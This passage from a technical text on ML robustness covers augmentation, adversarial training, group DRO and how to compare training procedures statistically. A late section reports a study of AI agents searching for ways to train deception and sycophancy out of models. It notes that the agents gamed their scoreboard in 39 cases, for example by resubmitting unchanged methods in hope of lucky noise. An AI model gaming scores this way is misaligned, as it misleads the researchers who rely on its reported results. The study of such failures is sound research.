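Networks trained on one kind of distortion often memorise it and remain helpless against others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this with variety. Applying many random operations in a row gives variety, but the image soon becomes unrecognisable. AugMix therefore uses short chains of operations and blends the results with the original:

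1. Make three altered versions of a training image. For each, draw one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour shades, and apply them in sequence. Operations that come in different strengths get a random one.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and use them to average the three versions, pixel by pixel.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1. The blend is m times the original plus 1 − m times the average.
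4. Repeat all this to get a second blend.
5. Run the model on the original and on both blends, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss below.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.4, the blend is 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three altered versions. With p₀ for the model's predicted probabilities on the original and p₁ and p₂ for those on the blends, the loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j\,\|\,M\big),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

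KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when all three predictions agree. Training compares only the prediction for the original with the correct label, but it also penalises the model for predicting differently on the blends, so the method still assumes that blending preserves the label.

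Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images in ten categories with the same types of corruption as ImageNet-C. One network's error fell from 26.9% with standard training to 11.2% with AugMix, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. They then added the method's components in turn. Random chains of operations lowered the error to 17.0%, blending lowered it to 13.1%, and the agreement term lowered it to 11.2%. Adding Mixup, which blends pairs of different training images and their labels, raised the error to 13.3%.

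On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. The gain was uneven, and the corruption error for one kind of blur was still 80%.

Anyone adapting AugMix to X-rays has to choose operations that suit both the expected shift and the task. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out contrast, brightness and other operations that overlapped with their test corruptions, but a hospital whose devices differ in contrast may need those operations. They also show that recolouring a photograph can make a bird look like another species.

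### Adversarial training

The developers may not know which changes will hurt the model. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

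S is the set of permitted changes δ to an image, for example those that alter each pixel by at most eight grey levels out of 255. The inner maximum is the highest loss L that any permitted change to the image can produce, and 𝔼 averages it over the data. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this average as small as possible.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it with projected gradient descent. It calculates in which direction each pixel should move to increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any that have gone beyond the limit, and repeats:

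$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the operation that pulls the image back. After several steps, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, then moves to the next batch. The search slows training. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) used ten steps per batch, and training took about ten times as long.

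Mądry and colleagues' best model for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46%.

The search for the inner maximum is the kind of adversarial test an auditor runs, but here it provides a training signal and does not certify the finished model. If the true maximum were small for an image, no permitted change could fool the model on it, but the search finds only a lower bound on that maximum. To check how much the search might miss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were close together, which is encouraging, but the researchers concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. An auditor also has to attack the final model on new images, preferably with other methods as well, because the searches during training attack earlier versions of the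 parameters on training images.

Even a perfect search would cover only the changes in S. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, also minimizes a maximum, but over groups of cases instead of changes to a single image. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Suppose 900 X-rays are taken in the X-ray room and 100 at the bedside. One model has an average loss of 0.1 on the first group and 1.0 on the second, and another has 0.25 and 0.4. The first model is better by the standard of ordinary training, because its overall average loss is 0.19 against 0.265. Group DRO favors the second, because its highest group loss is 0.4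 against 1.0. If bedside images later make up half of the total, the second model also has the lower average loss, 0.325 against 0.55.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

where g is a group and n_g the number of its training cases. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Making that one small therefore covers every possible mixture. The developers need to know the group of each training case, though not of the cases the model will see in use.

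Group DRO on its own did not improve worst-group test accuracy for a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The data contained four groups, one for each combination of hair colour and gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With group DRO, the network was right on 100% of the training images in every group but only 41.1% of the test images in the worst one, the same as with ordinary training. Once a network fits all its training data, every group's loss is close to zero, so there is nothing left to correct by minimising the largest one. The low value of this inner maximum in training therefore did not guarantee that the network would be accurate on new images from every group.

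Regularization made group DRO effective. With a strong penalty on large parameters, the network could no longer fit all the training data, and group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty.

The recipe had to change for language. Sagawa and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a task in which a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. Early stopping with group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%, but the strong penalty did not help.

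### Architecture, pretrained models and retraining

Some strategies change the architecture, such as using a larger network or an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Corso and colleagues combined up to five models trained on wildlife photographs and improved nearly every measure of reliability, although adding a fifth model to the first four helped little.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that another organisation has trained on broad data, and inherit its weaknesses. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday image edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced the accuracy of classifiers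 built on the models. They propose further training as a remedy.

Further training, or fine-tuning, can greatly improve a model on a new task but leave it less robust to distribution shifts, as *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes. One remedy, tried on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, is to average each parameter's values from before and after fine-tuning. The averaged model is no slower than the original, and it did well both on the new task and under shift.

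Updating after deployment usually means retraining on recent data, which produces a new model that needs its own audit. For systems that adapt continuously, Corso and colleagues see two options: reassess the system each time it changes, or prove that the adaptation process is safe.

### What comparisons have found

A 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models cast doubt on whether augmentation helps with natural shifts. A year later, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested augmentation on new collections of real images. One contained 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of things that their network, a ResNet-50, had been trained to recognise in photographs. For another test, they trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on shopfronts in France. The table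 gives error rates in per cent.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | – | – |

"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced DeepAugment, which distorts each image in unusual ways by passing it through a second network while randomly disturbing that network's parameters and signals. Combined with AugMix, it cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points. On French shopfronts, AugMix lowered the error by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. None of the methods the paper tested, including larger networks and more training data, helped with every shift.

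Corso and colleagues compared augmentation with adversarial training on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera pictures. Adversarial training tended to increase resistance to attacks considerably, but it slightly reduced ordinary accuracy and, in the worst cases, also reduced robustness to natural shifts. The best models trained with AugMix or RandAugment, which applies random transformations one after another, improved on all five measured properties, including accuracy and the recognition of foreign inputs. But the researchers chose the training settings at random and concentrated on the best models, so this result better indicates what augmentation can achieve than what a developer should expect from one attempt.

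Recent results are also mixed. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five augmentation methods with standard training on corruptions, attacks and changes of visual style. Every method that sometimes produces images very close to the originals improved overall robustness, but StyleAug, which never does, did not. The StyleAug result is hard to reconcile with that of Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, who in 2021 cut the error on renditions from 63.9% to 58.5% by repainting training images in the style of artworks. The methods and the tests differ, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

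*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports that adding computer-generated chest X-rays to the training data improved diagnosis on test images from the original source and from an independent collection, and that adding more of them improved it further. Developers who use this strategy have to assume that an image generated to show a disease really shows it.

*Seeing Realism from Simulation* (2026) trains a robot-control model on either simulated demonstrations or ones with augmented video, and compares the results on seven tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Success rates rose with augmentation on all seven hard versions. For picking up two bottles, the rate rose from 14% to 20% in the hard version but fell from 40% to 36% in the easy one. All the rates are even numbers, which suggests about 50 attempts each, so the drop may amount to two more failures.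 Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether it is real.

### Choosing a strategy before trying it

Developers who have not yet tried a strategy on their own problem can justify it by citing earlier experiments in which it beat a default and arguing that their case resembles those experiments. Freiesleben and Grote's advice on X-ray backgrounds has this form. The earlier experiments give developers a reason to change the backgrounds only if they expect images from devices like those in the experiments.

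The test shift has to resemble the deployment shift in whatever respect produced the gain. Paintings and French shopfronts are both natural shifts, so a developer relying on that label might have chosen DeepAugment for a French street-photography service because it did well on paintings. The error rate would have risen from 56.7% to 59.1%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues suggest the results differ because augmentations that distort texture make networks rely less on it. Networks normally rely on texture heavily, so this helps them recognise a painted dog, but French shops differ in architecture and design.

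Strategies designed against attackers can also help little when the shift is natural. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, trained small networks to read house numbers in dark images and tested them on very bright ones. Standard training reached 44.3% accuracy. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny changes to individual pixels rather than a change in the whole image, reached 50.7%. Simple augmentation reached 77.7% and AugMix 82.6%, though both had the advantage of training with the same brightness function that produced the test images.

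Developers should compare training procedures as well as deployment distributions. Earlier studies credited Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, with making networks more resistant to attacks, but those studies combined them with classical augmentations such as flipping and rotation. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the methods both separately and together on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Used alone, Mixup and CutMix made networks markedly easier to attack than no augmentation did, even though CutMix improved ordinary accuracy. Combining them with classical augmentation improved robustness slightly over no augmentation, but classical augmentation alone improved it more. A developer who already flips and rotates images might therefore lose robustness by adding Mixup.

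Group DRO's assumption fails when a new group appears. Minimizing the larger of the losses on devices A and B protects the hospital against any change in how often it uses them, but gives no protection on device C if the training data contain no images like C's.

The developers can look at some of device C's images before they choose a strategy. If C's images match A's in contrast and sharpness but have different markers and borders, changing the backgrounds is reasonable to try. If C's images are just blurrier, changing the backgrounds doesn't address the difference, and a model retrained with new ones may well score 83% again.

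## How the effect of a strategy is measured

Suppose the developers change the backgrounds anyway, and the retrained model scores 88% on device C, where the old one scored 83%. The retrained model is better on this device, but the developers don't yet know whether changing backgrounds makes better models in general. Training involves chance, so if they trained both models again, the scores might be 84% and 85%. A claim about a strategy is about a training procedure, so it also covers models that nobody has trained yet.

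For the backgrounds, the claim might read, "On adult chest X-rays from device C, the models we train with changed backgrounds are more accurate on average than the models we train on the original images, with equal tuning." To support it, the developers have to train several models each way and state which default they are comparing against, because the choice of default can turn a gain into a loss. In the Mixup experiments of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, for example, the combined method did better than no augmentation but worse than flips and rotations alone.

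### One model and the procedure behind it

A test score can serve as an estimate of two different quantities, which Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define exactly. A training algorithm 𝒜 takes n examples and a random seed and returns a model f̂ₙ. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. For new cases (X, Y) from a distribution P, the two quantities are

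$$R_P(\hat f_n)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f_n(X),Y)\,\big|\,\hat f_n\big],\qquad R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})=\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat f_n)\big]$$

Luo and Barber distinguish the model risk, which is the error rate of one finished model, from the algorithm risk, which is the average model risk over all seeds and all training sets of size n that could be drawn from the distribution P. Their "algorithm" is the training procedure in an amelioration study. They draw training and test cases from the same distribution. For device C, the developers would train on images from one distribution and average the errors over another, but the distinction between one model's risk and the average risk would still apply.

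An audit concerns model risk, whereas the effect of a strategy is the difference in algorithm risk between the default procedure and the procedure with the strategy. Luo and Barber complain that researchers often treat model risk and algorithm risk as interchangeable, for instance by writing that logistic regression performs well on a problem when their evidence is the held-out score of a single fitted model. They don't rank one risk above the other. An analyst choosing which of two models to deploy wants to know which is more accurate. A researcher who proposes a new algorithm implies that it will also do better on other people's data, so she needs evidence about the algorithm.

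Luo and Barber refer their readers to Thomas Dietterich's earlier discussion of this distinction in *Approximate statistical tests for comparing supervised classification learning algorithms* (1998).

### Ten models on device C

In an invented example, the developers train five models by the default procedure and five on images with changed backgrounds. They test all ten on the same 400 new images from device C.

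| Procedure | Accuracy of the five models (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 83, 85, 81, 84, 82 | 83 | 1.6 |
| Changed backgrounds | 88, 86, 90, 84, 87 | 87 | 2.2 |

The mean gain is 4 points. The variances of the two sets of scores are 2.5 and 5, which gives a 95% interval of

$$4\pm 2.35\sqrt{\frac{2.5}{5}+\frac{5}{5}}\;\approx\;4\pm 2.9$$

or about 1.1 to 6.9 points. The factor 2.35 comes from the t distribution and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough idea of the variance. Zero lies outside the interval, so the developers have fair evidence that changing the backgrounds helps on device C, though the benefit might be anything from slight to large.

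Training only one model each way could have given very different estimates of the effect of augmentation. There are 25 ways to pair a default model with an augmented one. The augmented model is a point worse in one pair, ties with the default model in another, and is 9 points better in the most favorable pair.

The interval describes the average across models, but the hospital will use a single model. Two of the five augmented models score 86% and 84%, below the 87% floor, even though the strategy works. Since the average is right at the floor, the developers should expect about half of the models they train this way to fall below it.

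The audit rule's 5% risk of a false pass applies to a model that the developers chose before they saw the scores. If all five models were really just below the floor and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one of them would pass is about 23%. The best of the five scored 90% on 400 images, which gives a lower bound of 87.5%, high enough to pass if it had been the only model tested. Dividing the 5% risk among the five models lowers that bound to 86.5%, and the result changes from a pass to no verdict.

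The 90% score is probably partly luck, because the model that scores highest on a set of images tends to be one that those images happened to suit. Five models that each had a true accuracy of 87% and made unrelated errors would have a best score of about 89% on average. Models from one procedure tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces this upward bias but doesn't remove it. The developers can choose the 90% model, but they then have to freeze it and test it on fresh images from device C. They should collect more than 400, for the same reason as with device B.

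If the five runs of each procedure used the same training images and differed only in their seeds, the interval for the gain accounts for variation between seeds but not between training sets. A hospital that collected its own images might see a different gain. Luo and Barber cite 2003 work by Nadeau and Bengio, which found that ignoring this source of variation can severely undermine conclusions about an algorithm. The interval also doesn't account for variation from the choice of test images, because all ten models were tested on the same 400.

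### How much data a claim about a procedure needs

To estimate the risk of any one model, developers need only labelled cases that they did not use to build it. Luo and Barber proved that nothing comparable exists for algorithm risk. They consider black-box tests, which can run the training algorithm any number of times on real, resampled or simulated data, but can't use any theory of how it works. They also require the test to be valid without assumptions about the algorithm or the distribution. If the algorithm risk is at or above some limit τ, the probability that the test declares it to be below τ must be at most α.

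With N labelled examples in all, the chance that such a test recognises an algorithm whose risk R really is below the limit is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R}{R^{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

Here R^max is the highest error rate that any model could have, which is 1 if every image has a definite correct label. (The exact formula includes a small correction that shrinks as N grows.) The exponent N/n is the number of separate training sets that the data would fill, and the bound stays close to α unless this number is large. Luo and Barber give the example of testing whether an algorithm beats coin-tossing, using data that consist of one training set and one extra case. Even if the algorithm always produces perfect models, a valid test with α set to 5% can confirm that it beats a coin in at most about 10% of trials.

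The hospital's floor of 87% corresponds to a maximum error rate of 13%. Suppose the developers want an 80% chance of confirming that their procedure's average error is within this limit. By the formula, they need data for at least 20 training sets if the procedure never errs, and at least 50 if its average error is 8%. With 2,000 images per training set, they need at least 40,000 images in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

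A simple test shows where such numbers come from. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n of them and tests the model on the one left over. Each batch gives one independent right or wrong answer about the procedure, just as each test image gives one about a model. At this floor, the smallest sample that can pass is therefore 22 training sets without an error, compared with 22 images without an error in an audit. The test discards nearly all the information in each model, but Luo and Barber show that no valid black-box test can do much better when the data fill few training sets.

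Resampling doesn't remove the limit, because the training sets it produces reuse the same examples. Some procedures work well on most training sets but fail badly on the rest, and such a procedure might work well on every set that a developer can assemble from one sample.

Comparing two procedures is no easier. Luo and Barber prove a similar bound for the comparison. It implies that if the true gain is 4 points, the developers need enough data for at least 70 training sets to have an 80% chance of confirming any gain at all. The five-run example seemed to confirm a gain with far less data because its interval of 1.1 to 6.9 assumes that further runs would scatter around their mean much as those five did. A procedure that produces a useless model one time in ten breaks that assumption, and 59% of the time none of the five runs would produce such a model.

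A weaker assumption, that the algorithm is stable, is enough only if the stability is extreme. An algorithm is stable if removing one example from its training set barely changes how well the resulting model does on new cases. With extreme stability, all models from the algorithm are about equally good, so testing one of them tests the algorithm. For algorithms without a random seed, Luo and Barber show that a model's risk differs from the algorithm risk by at most 2nβ on average, where n is the number of training examples and β is the average change in loss when one is removed. With 2,000 training images, this bound guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if removing an image affects whether the answer is right in no more than one new case in 400,000. If the developers can promise only one case in 1,000, the original limit applies in full. Kim and Barber found in 2023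 that black-box tests of stability face a similar limit, so the developers can't establish stability by experiment either.

Cross-validation is the most common way to get more use out of a small dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the images into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. They average the five scores and then usually train a final model on all the images. None of the five scores comes from testing that final model. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The estimate is therefore more useful to a developer choosing between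 strategies than to an auditor, who needs to know the error of a particular model.

Any two of the developer's five training sets share three quarters of their images, so error bars that treat the five scores as independent can be too narrow. Each model also trains on only four fifths of the data. Dietterich, quoted by Luo and Barber, remarked that conclusions about an algorithm depend on assuming that its performance changes smoothly with training set size.

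### Models that tie on the ordinary test

The scatter between runs often appears only after a distribution shift, so developers can't rely on ordinary testing to find and discard the weaker models. The COVID-19 models of DeGrave and colleagues had nearly identical scores on data from the same source as their training data, but clearly different scores at a new site.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain this by comparing training to solving a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Suppose an X-ray model computes a score a × L + b × M, where L is 1 if the lungs show signs of disease and M is 1 if the image has a certain marker, and it diagnoses COVID-19 when the score exceeds one half. If every ill patient in the training data has both the signs and the marker, and every healthy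 patient has neither, any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. On images from a device that prints no markers, a model with a = 0.9 still recognises ill patients, while one with a = 0.2 misses them all. Both models do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test data, so which one training produces may depend on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on the ordinary test. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a model has to use a shortcut to do best on the training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks can carry information that is not in the rest of the image, so a model that ignores them does worse on the ordinary test. Retraining such a network with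 another seed should produce the same defect, whereas an underspecified pipeline may produce a sound model with one seed and a poor one with the next.

To test whether the data was causing models to lose performance, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in details that don't affect ordinary performance, such as the random seed, and compared them on stress tests. Some of these tests compare accuracy across subgroups. Others use a shifted dataset, such as images with added noise, or alter individual inputs to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. If every model had lost the same amount, the cause would have been the data, but the losses varied between models in applications that included computer vision, medical imaging and predicting clinical risk from health records.

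A single default model is therefore a poor benchmark for measuring a strategy. It might come from a seed that happened to avoid the marker, and a useful strategy would then appear to do nothing. A strategy may also help by reducing the spread between models as well as by raising their average, so developers should report both the average and the spread. In the invented example, the average rose, but the spread also rose, from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Five runs are too few to show that the increase in spread is real.

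Good results on one property don't guarantee good results on another either. Corso and colleagues compared more than 500 models on ordinary accuracy, accuracy under shift, resistance to attack, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and recognition of foreign inputs. These five properties were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets. The researchers consider this consistent with underspecification. A developer who wants to know what a strategy does under a certain shift therefore has to measure its effect under that shift.

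### Giving the default a fair chance

Repeated training doesn't help if the developers have put more work into the strategy than into the default. Suppose a strategy has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the strategy, reports the best score and runs the default once will on average see a gain of 3.7 points, nearly as much as the gain from changing the backgrounds on device C.

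In 2020 this kind of imbalance was a serious problem in domain generalization, a field that trains models on data from several sources, or domains, and tests them on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) noticed that researchers compared their algorithms on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, and that some did not describe how they had chosen the settings. They built a common test bed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. The algorithms included group DRO and the default, ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM).

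The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm on each test domain. They then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting parameters and divisions of the data, so that their error bars would include random variation from tuning. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 candidates. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domain. The third, which they call an oracle, picks the settings that do best on images from the test domain, so it uses information that developers would not have before deployment. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on unseen domains.

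| Algorithm | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (default) | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

CORAL and MMD are designed to make the network's internal representations of images statistically similar across domains. None of the eight algorithms beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ERM outperformed the best published results on four standard datasets. On one set of pictures of household objects, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning account for this. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier algorithms, which might also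 improve with the same changes. But their result shows how much of a strategy's apparent gain can come from comparing it with a weak default.

The selection method affected the averages more than the algorithm did, mostly because of one dataset, Colored MNIST. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. ERM scored 52.0% on it with settings chosen on the training domains, 34.2% with a domain left out and 58.5% with the oracle. Without this dataset, the three averages for ERM would be much closer together, at 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%.

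Results on the same dataset show how unequal tuning can create an apparent gain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, no better than ERM. With the oracle, which chooses settings on the test domain, it scored 70.2%, almost 12 points above ERM tuned the same way. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would report a gain of 18 points. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. In an amelioration study, tuning is part of the training procedure, so developers have to compare whole procedures.

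DomainBed's ranking is dated, since it covers nine algorithms on the networks of 2020. Its baseline, ERM, also included random crops, flips and colour changes on every dataset except the two made of handwritten digits. On the augmented datasets, the experiments therefore show what the other eight algorithms added to augmentation, but not how much augmentation itself contributed.

More recent comparisons still have the problem that DomainBed addressed. For example, the 2021 and 2025 results on restyled training images conflict, and only an experiment that runs both methods under the same conditions could show why.

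### A search for strategies by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested training strategies for language models on a much larger scale. The researchers studied whether AI agents could find ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. They worked in a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, which they call alignment failures. These include deception, invented claims and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

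For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. They could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks for that failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. If the original scored 0.6 and the trained model 0.9, the method closed 75% of the gap.

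The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40% instead of 57%. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, its score is zero.

The default in this score is the small model without further training, so the score shows whether a method has an effect, but not whether it beats another sensible way of training. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stronger comparison for seven of the ten failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, and trained a model from each idea with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

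The agents had more opportunity to tune their methods than the human researchers did. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The published numbers should be read with similar caution. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the second averages the proposals of six people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

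The study also includes a fairer comparison that has received less emphasis. The researchers ran 30 searches in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, on the same seven failures and with the same models. Performance was similar. Here the strategy was the human idea, the default was a search without it, and both had many runs, so the finding that the idea helped little or not at all is more informative than the comparison between agents and humans.

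Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked beyond the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing for. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. Some hidden benchmarks came from a new dataset, and others from an unseen part of a dataset that the agents were already optimizing for, such as a new set of games. For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' own scoreboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark as a validation set to choose among the leading methods. They judged the chosen methods with Petri, a program in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and did not use its results to select methods. The chosen methods reduced the behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked when the researchers applied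 them to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

In a follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing the Petri score throughout, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

The agents also discovered that they could pick a lucky run. The researchers searched the records of 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method because noise might raise its score. One such rerun reached the top three on its scoreboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

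The last check was meant to catch methods that made a model less capable. It used 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed only if the 95% interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the original. With samples this small, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the check only catches drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. An appendix to the retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that instruction-following fell for all ten final methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

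All ten passed. Anthropic concludes in its summary that the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities", but claims in the appendix only that the check rules out a collapse. The hospital's audit reverses the burden of proof, so a model passes only if the evidence shows that it is above the floor. A model that may have lost 12 points wouldn't pass there just because the sample was too small to prove the loss.

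## Why a more stable model is not always a better one

Auditors and developers can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One model is right on 80% of ordinary test cases and 75% of cases from a shifted distribution. Another is right on 90% and 76%. An audit with a tolerance of 5 percentage points passes the first model and fails the second, which loses 14 points, even though the second is more accurate under the shift.

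The 90% model is also more accurate on any mixture of ordinary and shifted cases. If a share s of the cases comes from the shifted distribution, it leads by 10 − 9s percentage points, which is never less than 1. A hospital that cares only about how many patients get the right diagnosis should therefore choose the 90% model, even though it failed the robustness test.

Taori and colleagues still call the 80% model more robust, because it loses less accuracy. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that gives the same ranking. It divides accuracy under the shift by ordinary accuracy, so a model that loses nothing scores 1. The 80% model scores 0.94 and the 90% model scores 0.84.

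### Limiting the drop or setting a floor

In its audit, the hospital converted a limit of a 5-point drop from a 92% baseline into a floor of 87%. For a single model with a known baseline, the two standards are the same. They differ when the hospital compares models with different baselines, because the same drop limit sets a higher floor for the model with the higher baseline.

A drop limit can also reward a developer for making a model worse. If the developer of the 90% model made it answer wrongly on a tenth of the ordinary cases it now gets right, its ordinary accuracy would fall to 81%, the drop would shrink to 5 points and the model would pass the audit, with no benefit to patients. With a floor, the developer would gain nothing by doing this.

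The drop still matters. A loss of 14 points suggests that the model relies on something the shift altered, so the auditor should ask what a slightly larger shift would do. Doctors who have learned to trust a model with 90% accuracy may check it too rarely when its accuracy falls to 76%. If the shifted cases all come from one ward, patients there get much worse service than patients elsewhere.

A hospital could demand both a floor of 75% and a drop of at most 5 points, but it would then reject the 90% model in favour of one that is less accurate everywhere. That makes sense only if stability is worth the extra wrong diagnoses. Where accuracy is what matters, the auditor should judge the model by the floor, but also report the drop and investigate a large one. Freiesleben and Grote's requirement that a model first do well on ordinary data excludes the coin-tossing model, but it doesn't solve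 this problem, because the 90% model meets the requirement and still drops by more than 5 points.

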